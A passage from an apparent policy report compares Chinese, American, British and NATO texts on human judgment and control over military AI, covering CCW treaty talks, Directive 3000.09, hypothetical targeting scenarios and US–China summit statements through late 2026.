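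At the same preparatory meeting, China spoke first in the general debate. According to the United Nations' transcript of the opening session, it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work". The next day's transcript records that China welcomed the expert group's report and expected the conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. This did not amount to support for negotiating a treaty, because China was referring to negotiations over the mandate and left open whether that mandate should be to negotiate, discuss or study.

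This put China between two clearer positions. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. It also said that people must control these weapons, but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. On that point, Russia's position is hard to distinguish from what China had proposed in 2022 for acceptable weapons.

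### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty proposed two timetables for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

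The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon the draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the text still directed states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three all of these words were gone.

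States at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nobody committed to binding rules and gives 2028 as the date for a possible accord. China had observed in 2016 that most states denied that autonomous weapons existed, but Brazil's delegate told the conference that they were already in use.

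Published accounts contain very little about what China did. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s report, lists China and Iran with European and NATO states among those that "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase could describe a government that wants a protocol or one that merely wouldn't block it. The phrase also doesn't indicate whether China wanted the protocol to include prohibitions, or whether it repeated its condition that states agree on definitions first. Løvold's account of the closing hours, much of which delegates spent in a closed meeting, mentions Russia and the United States but not China.

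The accounts disagree about the role of the United States. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow. The diplomats in Bot Mutiny's summary say that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a compromise. According to the summary, the United States also told the conference that Xi and President Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. None of these accounts accuses China of obstruction.

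China also had no need to obstruct. Under a consensus rule, other governments with doubts can leave the objection to the most determined opponent and express willingness without having to act on it. If Russia had accepted the two o'clock text, China would have had to agree to an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions or object to it in front of the delegations that had just heard it welcome new rules. China never faced that choice, so its behaviour is as consistent with relief as with sincere support.

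The mandate suits China because it keeps the work in the CCW, requires consensus at every step and postpones the question of whether any outcome will be legally binding. It also makes it easier to test China's condition that states agree on what the weapons are before negotiating a treaty. In September, China accepted a report that characterises the weapons, so other delegations can now ask whether that characterisation is enough and, if not, which part of the definition is still missing.

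## Chinese texts and Western guidance compared

American, British and NATO texts on military AI call for much the same human involvement as the Chinese ones, and their wording is almost as loose. The largest difference is that the United States has published rules that bind its own forces and name the officials who must approve most autonomous weapons, while China has published nothing comparable. Both sides have written mainly about weapons, however, and they offer little guidance to a commander who must decide within minutes whether to follow a program's advice.

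### Western guidance in December 2026

The central American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds every part of the department, including the services and the combatant commands. The department can rewrite it without Congress because it is not a statute.

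In June 2026 President Trump ordered the "Secretary of War" to update the January 2023 version within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

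The memorandum also requires national-security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, planning software as well as weapons, is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. The memorandum's accountability paragraph makes commanders answerable for free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but not for mistaken strikes.

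The five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted for the department's AI in February 2020 also cover planning software. The first requires personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The directive applies these principles to weapons.

Congress may make the rules more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. If enacted, the bill would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress in October to put strong safeguards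 into the bill.

In February 2023, Washington launched a declaration for other governments to endorse. The U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is not legally binding. It calls for armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and China was not among them. One of the ten measures in the final text is that states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and resist automation bias.

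British policy dates from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise these weapons in real time or set limits beforehand, since a ship's defences may have to fire at a hypersonic missile before anyone could react. For AI that is not part of a weapon, the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs, and the ministry must define how people exercise control throughout the system's life. Joint Service Publication 936, a set of internal rules from November 2024, turns these principles into instructions.

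NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021. They took the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the American principles almost unchanged and added that clear human responsibility must apply.

| Text | Operative words | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Every part of the US Defense Department |
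| American ethical principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | The department's personnel, as policy |
| NSPM-11 | "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | American national-security agencies |
| Political Declaration | "a responsible human chain of command and control" | No force; it is a political commitment by states |
| British policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" | The Ministry of Defence and British forces, through Publication 936 |
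| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | No force, until a member state or a NATO headquarters writes them into its own orders |

### Why the American standard asks for judgment

Earlier editions of the Congressional Research Service's primer explain that the American standard requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control of it. For example, an officer might check that no houses are near a known air-defence site, then launch an anti-radar missile at it. The officer has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody controls the missile in flight.

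An operator can also have full control over a weapon and exercise hardly any judgment. In a 2018 paper for the CCW's expert group, the American delegation described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. This example is a good argument for the American wording, and an even better one for regulating decision-support systems, because people can approve recommendations by reflex as easily at a planning screen as at a weapon's console.

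Requiring manual control would also rule out equipment that armed forces have used for decades, such as homing missiles and automatic ship defences. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The American mission to the UN argued in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on factors including the weapon's surroundings, its function, the time available and how it might fail. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea may need very little human attention during an attack, while a drone that hunts vehicles in a town needs a great deal.

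The US Department of Defense's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is so broad that almost any arrangement can be called appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. China had made the same complaint about "human judgement" in 2016.

The directive does add more definite requirements to the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request new instructions from the operator. An engineer can test this by sending the weapon outside its area and watching what it does, but no comparable test shows whether an officer thought carefully before launching it. The requirements for the machine are therefore the easiest part of the American standard to enforce.

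### Matching texts, and practice

China's papers for the UN are best compared with the Political Declaration. In both, a government states its position to other governments and gives no orders to soldiers. The Western equivalent of a signed PLA Daily essay is an essay in a professional journal such as the US Army War College's *War Room*. Directive 3000.09 would correspond to an order from the Central Military Commission, but no such order on AI and command is public.

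Comparing texts of different kinds exaggerates the contrast. The American document contains numbered requirements and names responsible officials because it is a directive, while Zhang and Meng discuss intuition and military genius because they are writing an essay. American policy would look as unfinished as China's to foreigners who knew it only from officers' essays and ambassadors' speeches.

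A published rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) summarises the GAO's main findings in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts remained incomplete. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025.

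The GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, including software that identifies targets and software that supports tactical decisions. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use.

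Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The survey still shows that the general principles, the main American rules for planning software, have less effect than their wording suggests. It is not evidence that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the GAO review distinguished from a department instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", so officials are under pressure to move quickly.

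Practice can also be stricter than the directive. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly recognise and track targets by itself. Its maker markets it as supervised by an operator, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack, which the directive does not require.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders can read the American rule but usually cannot see how it is used in practice. For China, they lack both the rule and evidence of its use. China is therefore less transparent, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of published documents implies.

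### Six points of comparison

The table groups the British, NATO and Declaration texts together because their wording is similar. The last column describes the predominant view in PLA essays, though some writers disagree with it.

| Point | American directive | British, NATO and Declaration texts | China's papers for the UN | PLA essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they govern | Weapons | Military AI in general, with a special British rule for weapons | Weapons, in the clauses on control; all military AI, in those on responsibility | The commander's decision |
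| Whose judgment counts | Commanders and operators | The relevant people, rarely by post | Humans in general | The commander |
| When people exercise it | On authorising a weapon's use, and while they can still deactivate it | From design to use | Over the whole life of a weapon, with suspension at any time | On choosing a plan and adjusting it |
| What makes it adequate | An "appropriate" level, a clear interface and successful tests | Care and understanding "appropriate" to the context | "Necessary" interaction and the ability to suspend | No agreed test |
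| Review and training | Senior approval twice, with exceptions; tests; training | Oversight by senior officials; training | Training; otherwise each country's own measures | Practice in deciding under uncertainty |
| Who answers for error | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Humans, whose responsibility must be clear | Humans, through an accountability mechanism | The commander |

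The American directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which would normally include a program that compares plans for a staff. But the boundary is uncertain because, under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon can include functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. The same ranking software might therefore be covered when it is part of a missile battery but not when it runs on a headquarters computer. Just Security also considers it unclear how the definitions apply to AI agents that propose courses of action, and recommends that the Pentagon settle this in the update.

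China's clauses on control have the same problem, because they too depend on the meaning of "weapon system". British and NATO principles avoid it by covering all kinds of AI, but this makes them general. A British staff officer who wants to know how closely to check a ranked list learns from them only that the relevant people must understand the output.

PLA authors are much more definite than the American directive about whose judgment counts. They reserve the decision for the commander, while the directive mentions commanders and operators together and does not divide the work between them, so a sergeant at a console could supply the judgment it requires. This difference comes mostly from genre and does not show that Americans care less about command. The directive deals with the design of weapons, which many kinds of people operate, whereas PLA essays are about running a headquarters.

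Chinese and Western texts differ more in substance on when people exercise judgment. In 2022, China defined an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time. American and British policy allows people to exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing where and for how long a weapon may search. An anti-radar drone that nobody can recall could satisfy the American directive if it stayed inside a small area and stopped after an hour, but it would be neither acceptable nor banned under China's 2022 scheme.

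The American directive is the most detailed of these texts on what the operator must be able to see. The interface has to show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. The technology must also be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it. China asks for reliable and manageable technology but sets no comparable requirements for the interface. Even the American requirements don't cover the age of the information behind a target, so an officer can understand every control and still not know that the photograph used to identify the target is three weeks old.

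Chinese texts and Western guidance differ most in their review procedures. In the United States, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must approve it again before it is fielded. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review.

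Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other material targets, or systems that apply certain kinds of non-lethal force. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. These exceptions are wide, but a designer can find out which category a weapon belongs to and whose approval it needs. China's 2022 paper leaves supervision of acceptable weapons to each country. The United States has published its rules in Directive 3000.09, but China has not published an equivalent.

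All the texts rule out blaming the machine, but none divides responsibility among the people involved. The American directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, so several people may be at fault for one strike. The signatures from the senior review at least record who approved the weapon. PLA essays hold the commander responsible, which is clearer but may be unfair when the mistake was the designer's. As the river example showed, a commander who expects harsher punishment for overruling the software than for following it has a reason to follow it.

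### Six minutes to accept a strike plan

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters receives a strike plan from its software that ranks 24 targets by military value. Several are mobile missile launchers that will probably move in six minutes, so the commander must accept, change or reject the plan before then. The seventeenth target is a warehouse that a clinic moved into three weeks ago, after the software's map was made.

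A commander who read the whole list alone would have 15 seconds for each target. Four staff officers can help, and each needs two minutes to check one target against recent photographs and reports. If they work for four minutes and leave the last two minutes to the commander, they can check eight targets.

Suppose about one entry in twenty on such lists is wrong, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one error among 24 targets is then 71 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁴). If the officers check the top eight and remove every mistake there, the chance of an error among the 16 unchecked targets, which include the warehouse, is still 56 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

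The officers could use the same four minutes better by first checking the targets close to civilian buildings. If there are only six of these, including the warehouse, they can check them all and have time for two more. They would find the clinic and take it off the list. Other errors might remain, but these would be less likely to kill civilians. Whether six minutes is enough depends heavily on whether someone has decided in advance what to check.

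The American directive may not apply if the program only prepares plans, because such a program is probably not a weapon system. If accepting the plan sends firing data straight to the launchers, the whole arrangement could count as a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator selects the targets. That classification assumes that accepting a list of 24 targets with one click counts as selecting them. If it doesn't, the machine has selected them, and the system would look like an autonomous weapon, which the senior officials should have reviewed. The directive sets no minimum time or thought for selecting a target, so the Pentagon would have to interpret it to decide whether one click is enough.

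If the directive does apply, the commander must act with appropriate care. A commander who accepts the list after ten seconds, with four officers idle, has probably failed to do that. But the directive has no rule that six minutes is too short, and it doesn't require the staff to check targets near civilians first. The broader ethical principles add little, since they also call for appropriate judgment and care. Under the Senate committee's proposal, a covered system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, so investigators could discover the old map, but only after the strike.

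A British headquarters would also have to ask whether its people appropriately understood the software's output. A commander who does not know the age of the map arguably fails this test. The British principle comes closest to addressing the danger, although a commander could dispute what "appropriately" means. The Political Declaration also helps, because officers who had learned to resist automation bias, as it recommends, might ask what the program had missed. NATO's principles would call for judgment and care at an alliance headquarters, but national rules and the headquarters' own orders would determine what each officer had to do.

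China's diplomatic papers would have even less effect, because people fire the launchers and can refuse to, a person bears final responsibility, and the program's operator has presumably had the necessary training. The 2022 definition of autonomous weapons would exclude the planning program, which carries nothing lethal.

PLA essays offer more useful advice. Zhu and Cai want commanders to control key actions themselves, and Zhang and Meng advise choosing a plan that will still work when something unexpected happens over the one with the highest score. Following either recommendation might lead the commander to strike the launchers at once and leave the warehouse for later. That is sound staff work, but no published order requires it. An internal PLA order might require more than any of these texts, or much less.

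The strongest obligation in this case comes from the law of armed conflict, which long predates military AI. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. This duty applies to the decision to attack, whether or not the software itself is a weapon. China and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, treats the American, British and other allied wordings as different policies with the same legal basis, and that basis also extends to China.

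"Feasible", like "appropriate", depends on circumstances. With four officers and four minutes available, checking the six targets near civilian buildings was clearly feasible. If the headquarters received a new list every six minutes for ten hours, it would have 100 lists to handle, and its commander could argue that exhausted officers had done all they could. A court would then have to consider whether the people who set that pace had made verification impossible. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting could reach such a pace.

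### Differences of substance and of wording

Some of the best-known differences in vocabulary have little effect. In 2022 China used "human control" to mean mainly that people can suspend a weapon at any time. This is close to the meaning of "controllable" in the American memorandum, even though "human control" sounds stricter than "human judgment". The English version of the 2022 paper has "manageable" where the Chinese presumably has 可控, which literally means "controllable". British policy also uses "human control" and, like China, applies it to the whole life of a system.

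In another example, the 2021 Chinese paper makes humans the "final" subject of responsibility, while the Senate committee's draft refers to "ultimate human responsibility". The Chinese word, 最终, can mean either "final" or "ultimate", so someone reading only the English texts might mistake a translator's choice for a difference in doctrine. The adjectives "necessary", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" also have the same effect, letting each government decide how much human involvement a situation calls for.

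Translation can also create an apparent difference. The Defence Ministry, for example, translated a phrase meaning "forever under human control" as "absolute human control", which sounds stricter. The consensus report of September 2026 uses "control" and "judgment" together, so delegations no longer have to choose between them, but they still have to agree on what an operator must do.

China's idea of an acceptable weapon differs in substance from the American directive and is stricter in one respect, since it requires that people be able to suspend the weapon. This requirement would matter most for weapons that jamming has cut off from their operators. The American directive is stricter about what such a weapon must do if it cannot keep to the commander's intentions. It has to end the attack, because jamming prevents it from getting instructions. China has not specified what a weapon should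 do when it loses its communications link.

The published American approval procedure is also a substantive difference, though it shows less about how the two armies act than about what outsiders can check. The PLA may have equally demanding reviews in secret, but a foreign government cannot tell which Chinese officials must approve a weapon. It can ask whether the required officials approved an American weapon, even if the Pentagon declines to answer.

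### What neither side requires

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a commander to examine a recommendation. A fixed minimum would be a bad rule, since ten seconds may be enough against a missile over open water and an hour may be too little for a strike in a city. A more practical rule would limit the number of targets one person may accept in a given time. If each check takes two minutes, for example, one officer could accept at most three targets in six minutes. Such a limit would slow an army down, which is probably why no government has proposed it for its own forces.

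The texts also do not require anyone to compare a recommendation with a source that the software has not used. The American rules on testing and transparency help staff understand how a system works, but the system in the strike-plan case works as designed, using an out-of-date map, so calling someone who knows the district would be a better safeguard than an explanation of the algorithm.

Officers who reject a recommendation also lack specific protection. American and British officers can appeal to the law of war if an order is plainly unlawful, but most bad recommendations are only unwise. An officer who rejects one and turns out to be wrong depends on his superiors to be understanding. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could bring some of these cases to light. The repository would be more useful if it also recorded cases where people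 were right to overrule a system.

Most of these gaps are in units' working procedures, a level below national directives. The article on The Cove ends with five draft procedures for units because the Australian Army's formal doctrine doesn't yet include them. A headquarters could write one for itself in an afternoon. Had that procedure required staff to check every target near civilians before anyone accepted a list, they would have removed the clinic from the plan with time to spare.

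## What the differences mean for mutual expectations and shared norms

Foreign staffs also read these texts to learn how the other side will behave in a crisis, and may use them to predict who will decide. They may also agree to wording that the other side understands differently, and they cannot see from outside whether an officer weighed a recommendation or merely approved it. The predictions, the agreed wording and this uncertainty can each calm a crisis or make it worse.

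### Predicting who will decide

Suppose a Chinese coastal battery turns its fire-control radar, which guides missiles to a target, on an American destroyer that has just turned towards the shore. The captain's intelligence officer remembers the PLA Daily article of December 2024, covered by The Star, which said that "final decisions rest with human commanders". If that is true of the battery, someone ordered the radar turned on, and someone must give another order before the battery fires a missile. The captain can turn away, call on the radio and expect a person to consider the call. The article helps in this case because a captain who expected the battery to fire automatically would have a strong reason to shoot first.

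But the same belief can make the radar look more threatening than it is. Suppose the captain initially put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. A battery about to attack would turn on its radar 80 per cent of the time, while one whose officer had no such plan would do so only 5 per cent of the time. Detecting the radar should then raise the captain's estimate to 64 per cent (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045)). But if software turns the radar on in 40 per cent of harmless encounters, because it reacts to any warship that changes course, the correct estimate is only 18 per cent (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36)). A captain who trusted the article would mistake the software's automatic response for an officer's decision and overestimate the danger.

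The article is also a poor guide to how a battery operates. Its author also favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", so an officer might have set the radar's rule hours earlier and be asleep when the system applies it. Chinese readers can likewise wrongly assume that Directive 3000.09 requires a human in the loop. Predictions from these texts are most reliable for the decision to start a war, which almost every author on both sides leaves to people, and least reliable for the small tactical steps that begin an incident at sea.

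### The same words for different degrees of control

Suppose China and the United States both promise to keep their drones around a disputed reef "under human control". The Chinese drones choose their own targets, but an operator can call them back. The American drones have no receiver, so they can't be called back, but each searches for one hour inside an area that an officer chose. The first arrangement is acceptable under China's 2022 definition, and the second can be acceptable under the American standard.

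For fifty minutes the promise works, and crews on both sides hold their fire. Then a Chinese coastguard ship drifts into one of the boxes, and Beijing demands that Washington recall the drone. Washington can't recall it, so Beijing concludes that Washington lied. An American crew could be just as wrong if it assumed that the operator approved each attack by the Chinese drones. The promise would have been sound if both governments had first asked each other whether a person can stop the drone and whether a person chooses its target.

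The American and Chinese accounts of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 differ on military AI. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Both accounts may be accurate, since such summaries leave a lot out, but only Bessent's statement supports the claim of a military agreement.

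Bessent's version is also vague. Someone who only types in a password would count as "involved" in an operation, and nobody has said how large a "major" operation is. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

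The two governments use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and after an earlier summit in September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could matter later because "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more intelligent than people. A government that wanted to keep an ordinary planning program out of the talks could argue that the program isn't superintelligent.

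### An approval that nobody outside can judge

In a third case, an American ship shoots down a Chinese patrol aircraft, and Washington truthfully announces that an officer approved the shot. Beijing cannot tell from the announcement or the shootdown whether the officer spent three minutes comparing the track with other sensors or pressed "confirm" two seconds after the alert.

The announcement is reassuring if Beijing believes that the officer made an honest mistake, because the two governments can then treat the loss as an accident and argue about compensation. But Beijing could wrongly take "an officer approved it" to mean that Washington wanted the aircraft destroyed. Washington would also find it hard to blame a software malfunction, one of the most useful excuses in a crisis, because that might amount to admitting that it had broken its pledge that people always decide.

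In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's combat system had recorded that it was climbing. American investigators could reconstruct the mistake from those recordings, but they did not persuade Iran's government, which maintained that the attack was deliberate. A military can use good records to learn what its own people did, but a rival that had no part in making or checking those records has little reason to believe them.

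### What Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons

The most specific agreement between the two countries dates from 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that states should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had not made the nuclear statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point, so this agreement is better documented than the one Bessent described. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, considered the agreement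 the one notable development in an American summary that otherwise resembled the previous year's.

News reports made the sentence sound stronger. Dawn and The Star both wrote that the leaders had agreed that human beings, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The American sentence does not mention AI, although the one before it does, and it requires "control over the decision", which might mean less than making it. The leaders affirmed a need but did not commit to any action, set up inspections or describe either country's procedures.

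The larger gap concerns what happens before the decision. If early-warning software reports a 96 per cent chance that twelve missiles are on their way, leaving the leader eight minutes to respond, and the leader orders a nuclear launch, a human has kept control over the decision even if every fact behind it came from a faulty program. American policy already went further than the joint statement. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" covers early warning and advice, and the Lima sentence has no equivalent.

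The statement also doesn't cover conventional war, which could lead to nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American program that ranks targets might put a DF-26 launcher near the top of its list, and an officer might approve the strike without knowing which warhead the missile carried. Beijing could then believe that Washington was attacking its nuclear forces, even though both governments had respected the statement up to that point.

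The promise was easy to make because neither government is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. But it gave later negotiators an agreed sentence to build on, and adding the word "informing" to that sentence would have a large effect.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China did not build quickly on what they had agreed in Lima. Their officials had held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that new talks were planned and described them as the first official AI dialogue under Trump's present administration. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If Beijing shares that view, it may well be slow to offer anything in return.

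StratNews Global reported that Trump said he had discussed AI with Xi in Beijing earlier in the year. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal did not include chip export controls, which probably made it easier to accept.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit produced no formal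 AI agreement. This is consistent with Xinhua's list, because leaders can reach an understanding without signing a text.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps explained the summit's modest results in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. This is especially true of rules on command, because an army that makes its officers check more will usually act more slowly.

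Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials exchanged such practice for military software, they could compare what "judgment" and "control" require of an officer. But Bessent, who leads the American side, is Treasury secretary, and neither government has announced that soldiers will take part. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

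The incident channel is just as unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wants it for serious incidents involving either side's models. If software mistakenly pointed a battery's radar at a destroyer, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and the two governments have not said which line an officer should use. The officer would have only minutes, and working that out during the crisis would waste most of the time the channel is supposed to save.

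### The military AI summits and the General Assembly

Larger meetings have produced written commitments that go further. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover command software as well as weapons. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a call to action that keeps people responsible for decisions AI helps to shape. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

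The United States stopped signing the summit documents after a change of president. China declined to sign but repeated the principle of human responsibility elsewhere, including in its UN submission of April 2025, in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs also asked states to support the UN's role. Beijing may have preferred a forum where it has more influence. Neither country's signing record therefore shows that it changed its mind about human responsibility, and a rival can learn more from the summits about a government's diplomacy than about who makes decisions in its headquarters.

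Both countries supported resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The resolution asked governments for their views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which should have prompted them to discuss decision-support software. China nevertheless replied that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. It also offered further exchanges on what it calls a "people-centered approach" to military AI, which other governments could use to ask what the approach requires of a commander who reads a ranked list from such software. The consultations continued in Geneva in June 2026.

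In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. These systems include early warning, so the resolution covers more than the sentence agreed in Lima. The United States voted against it, even though its own policy is to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform a nuclear decision. The vote shows that a government can hold a principle but refuse to let others make it a standard for its forces.

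No process yet regulates decision-support software. The CCW deals with weapons, and the Lima statement covers only the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. REAIM and resolution 79/239 cover decision-support software, but their texts are not binding. Bessent's formula, that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, would also cover planning software. Of everything the two countries are said to have agreed, it has the broadest scope, but the evidence that they agreed to it is the weakest.

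### Do declarations cost anything?

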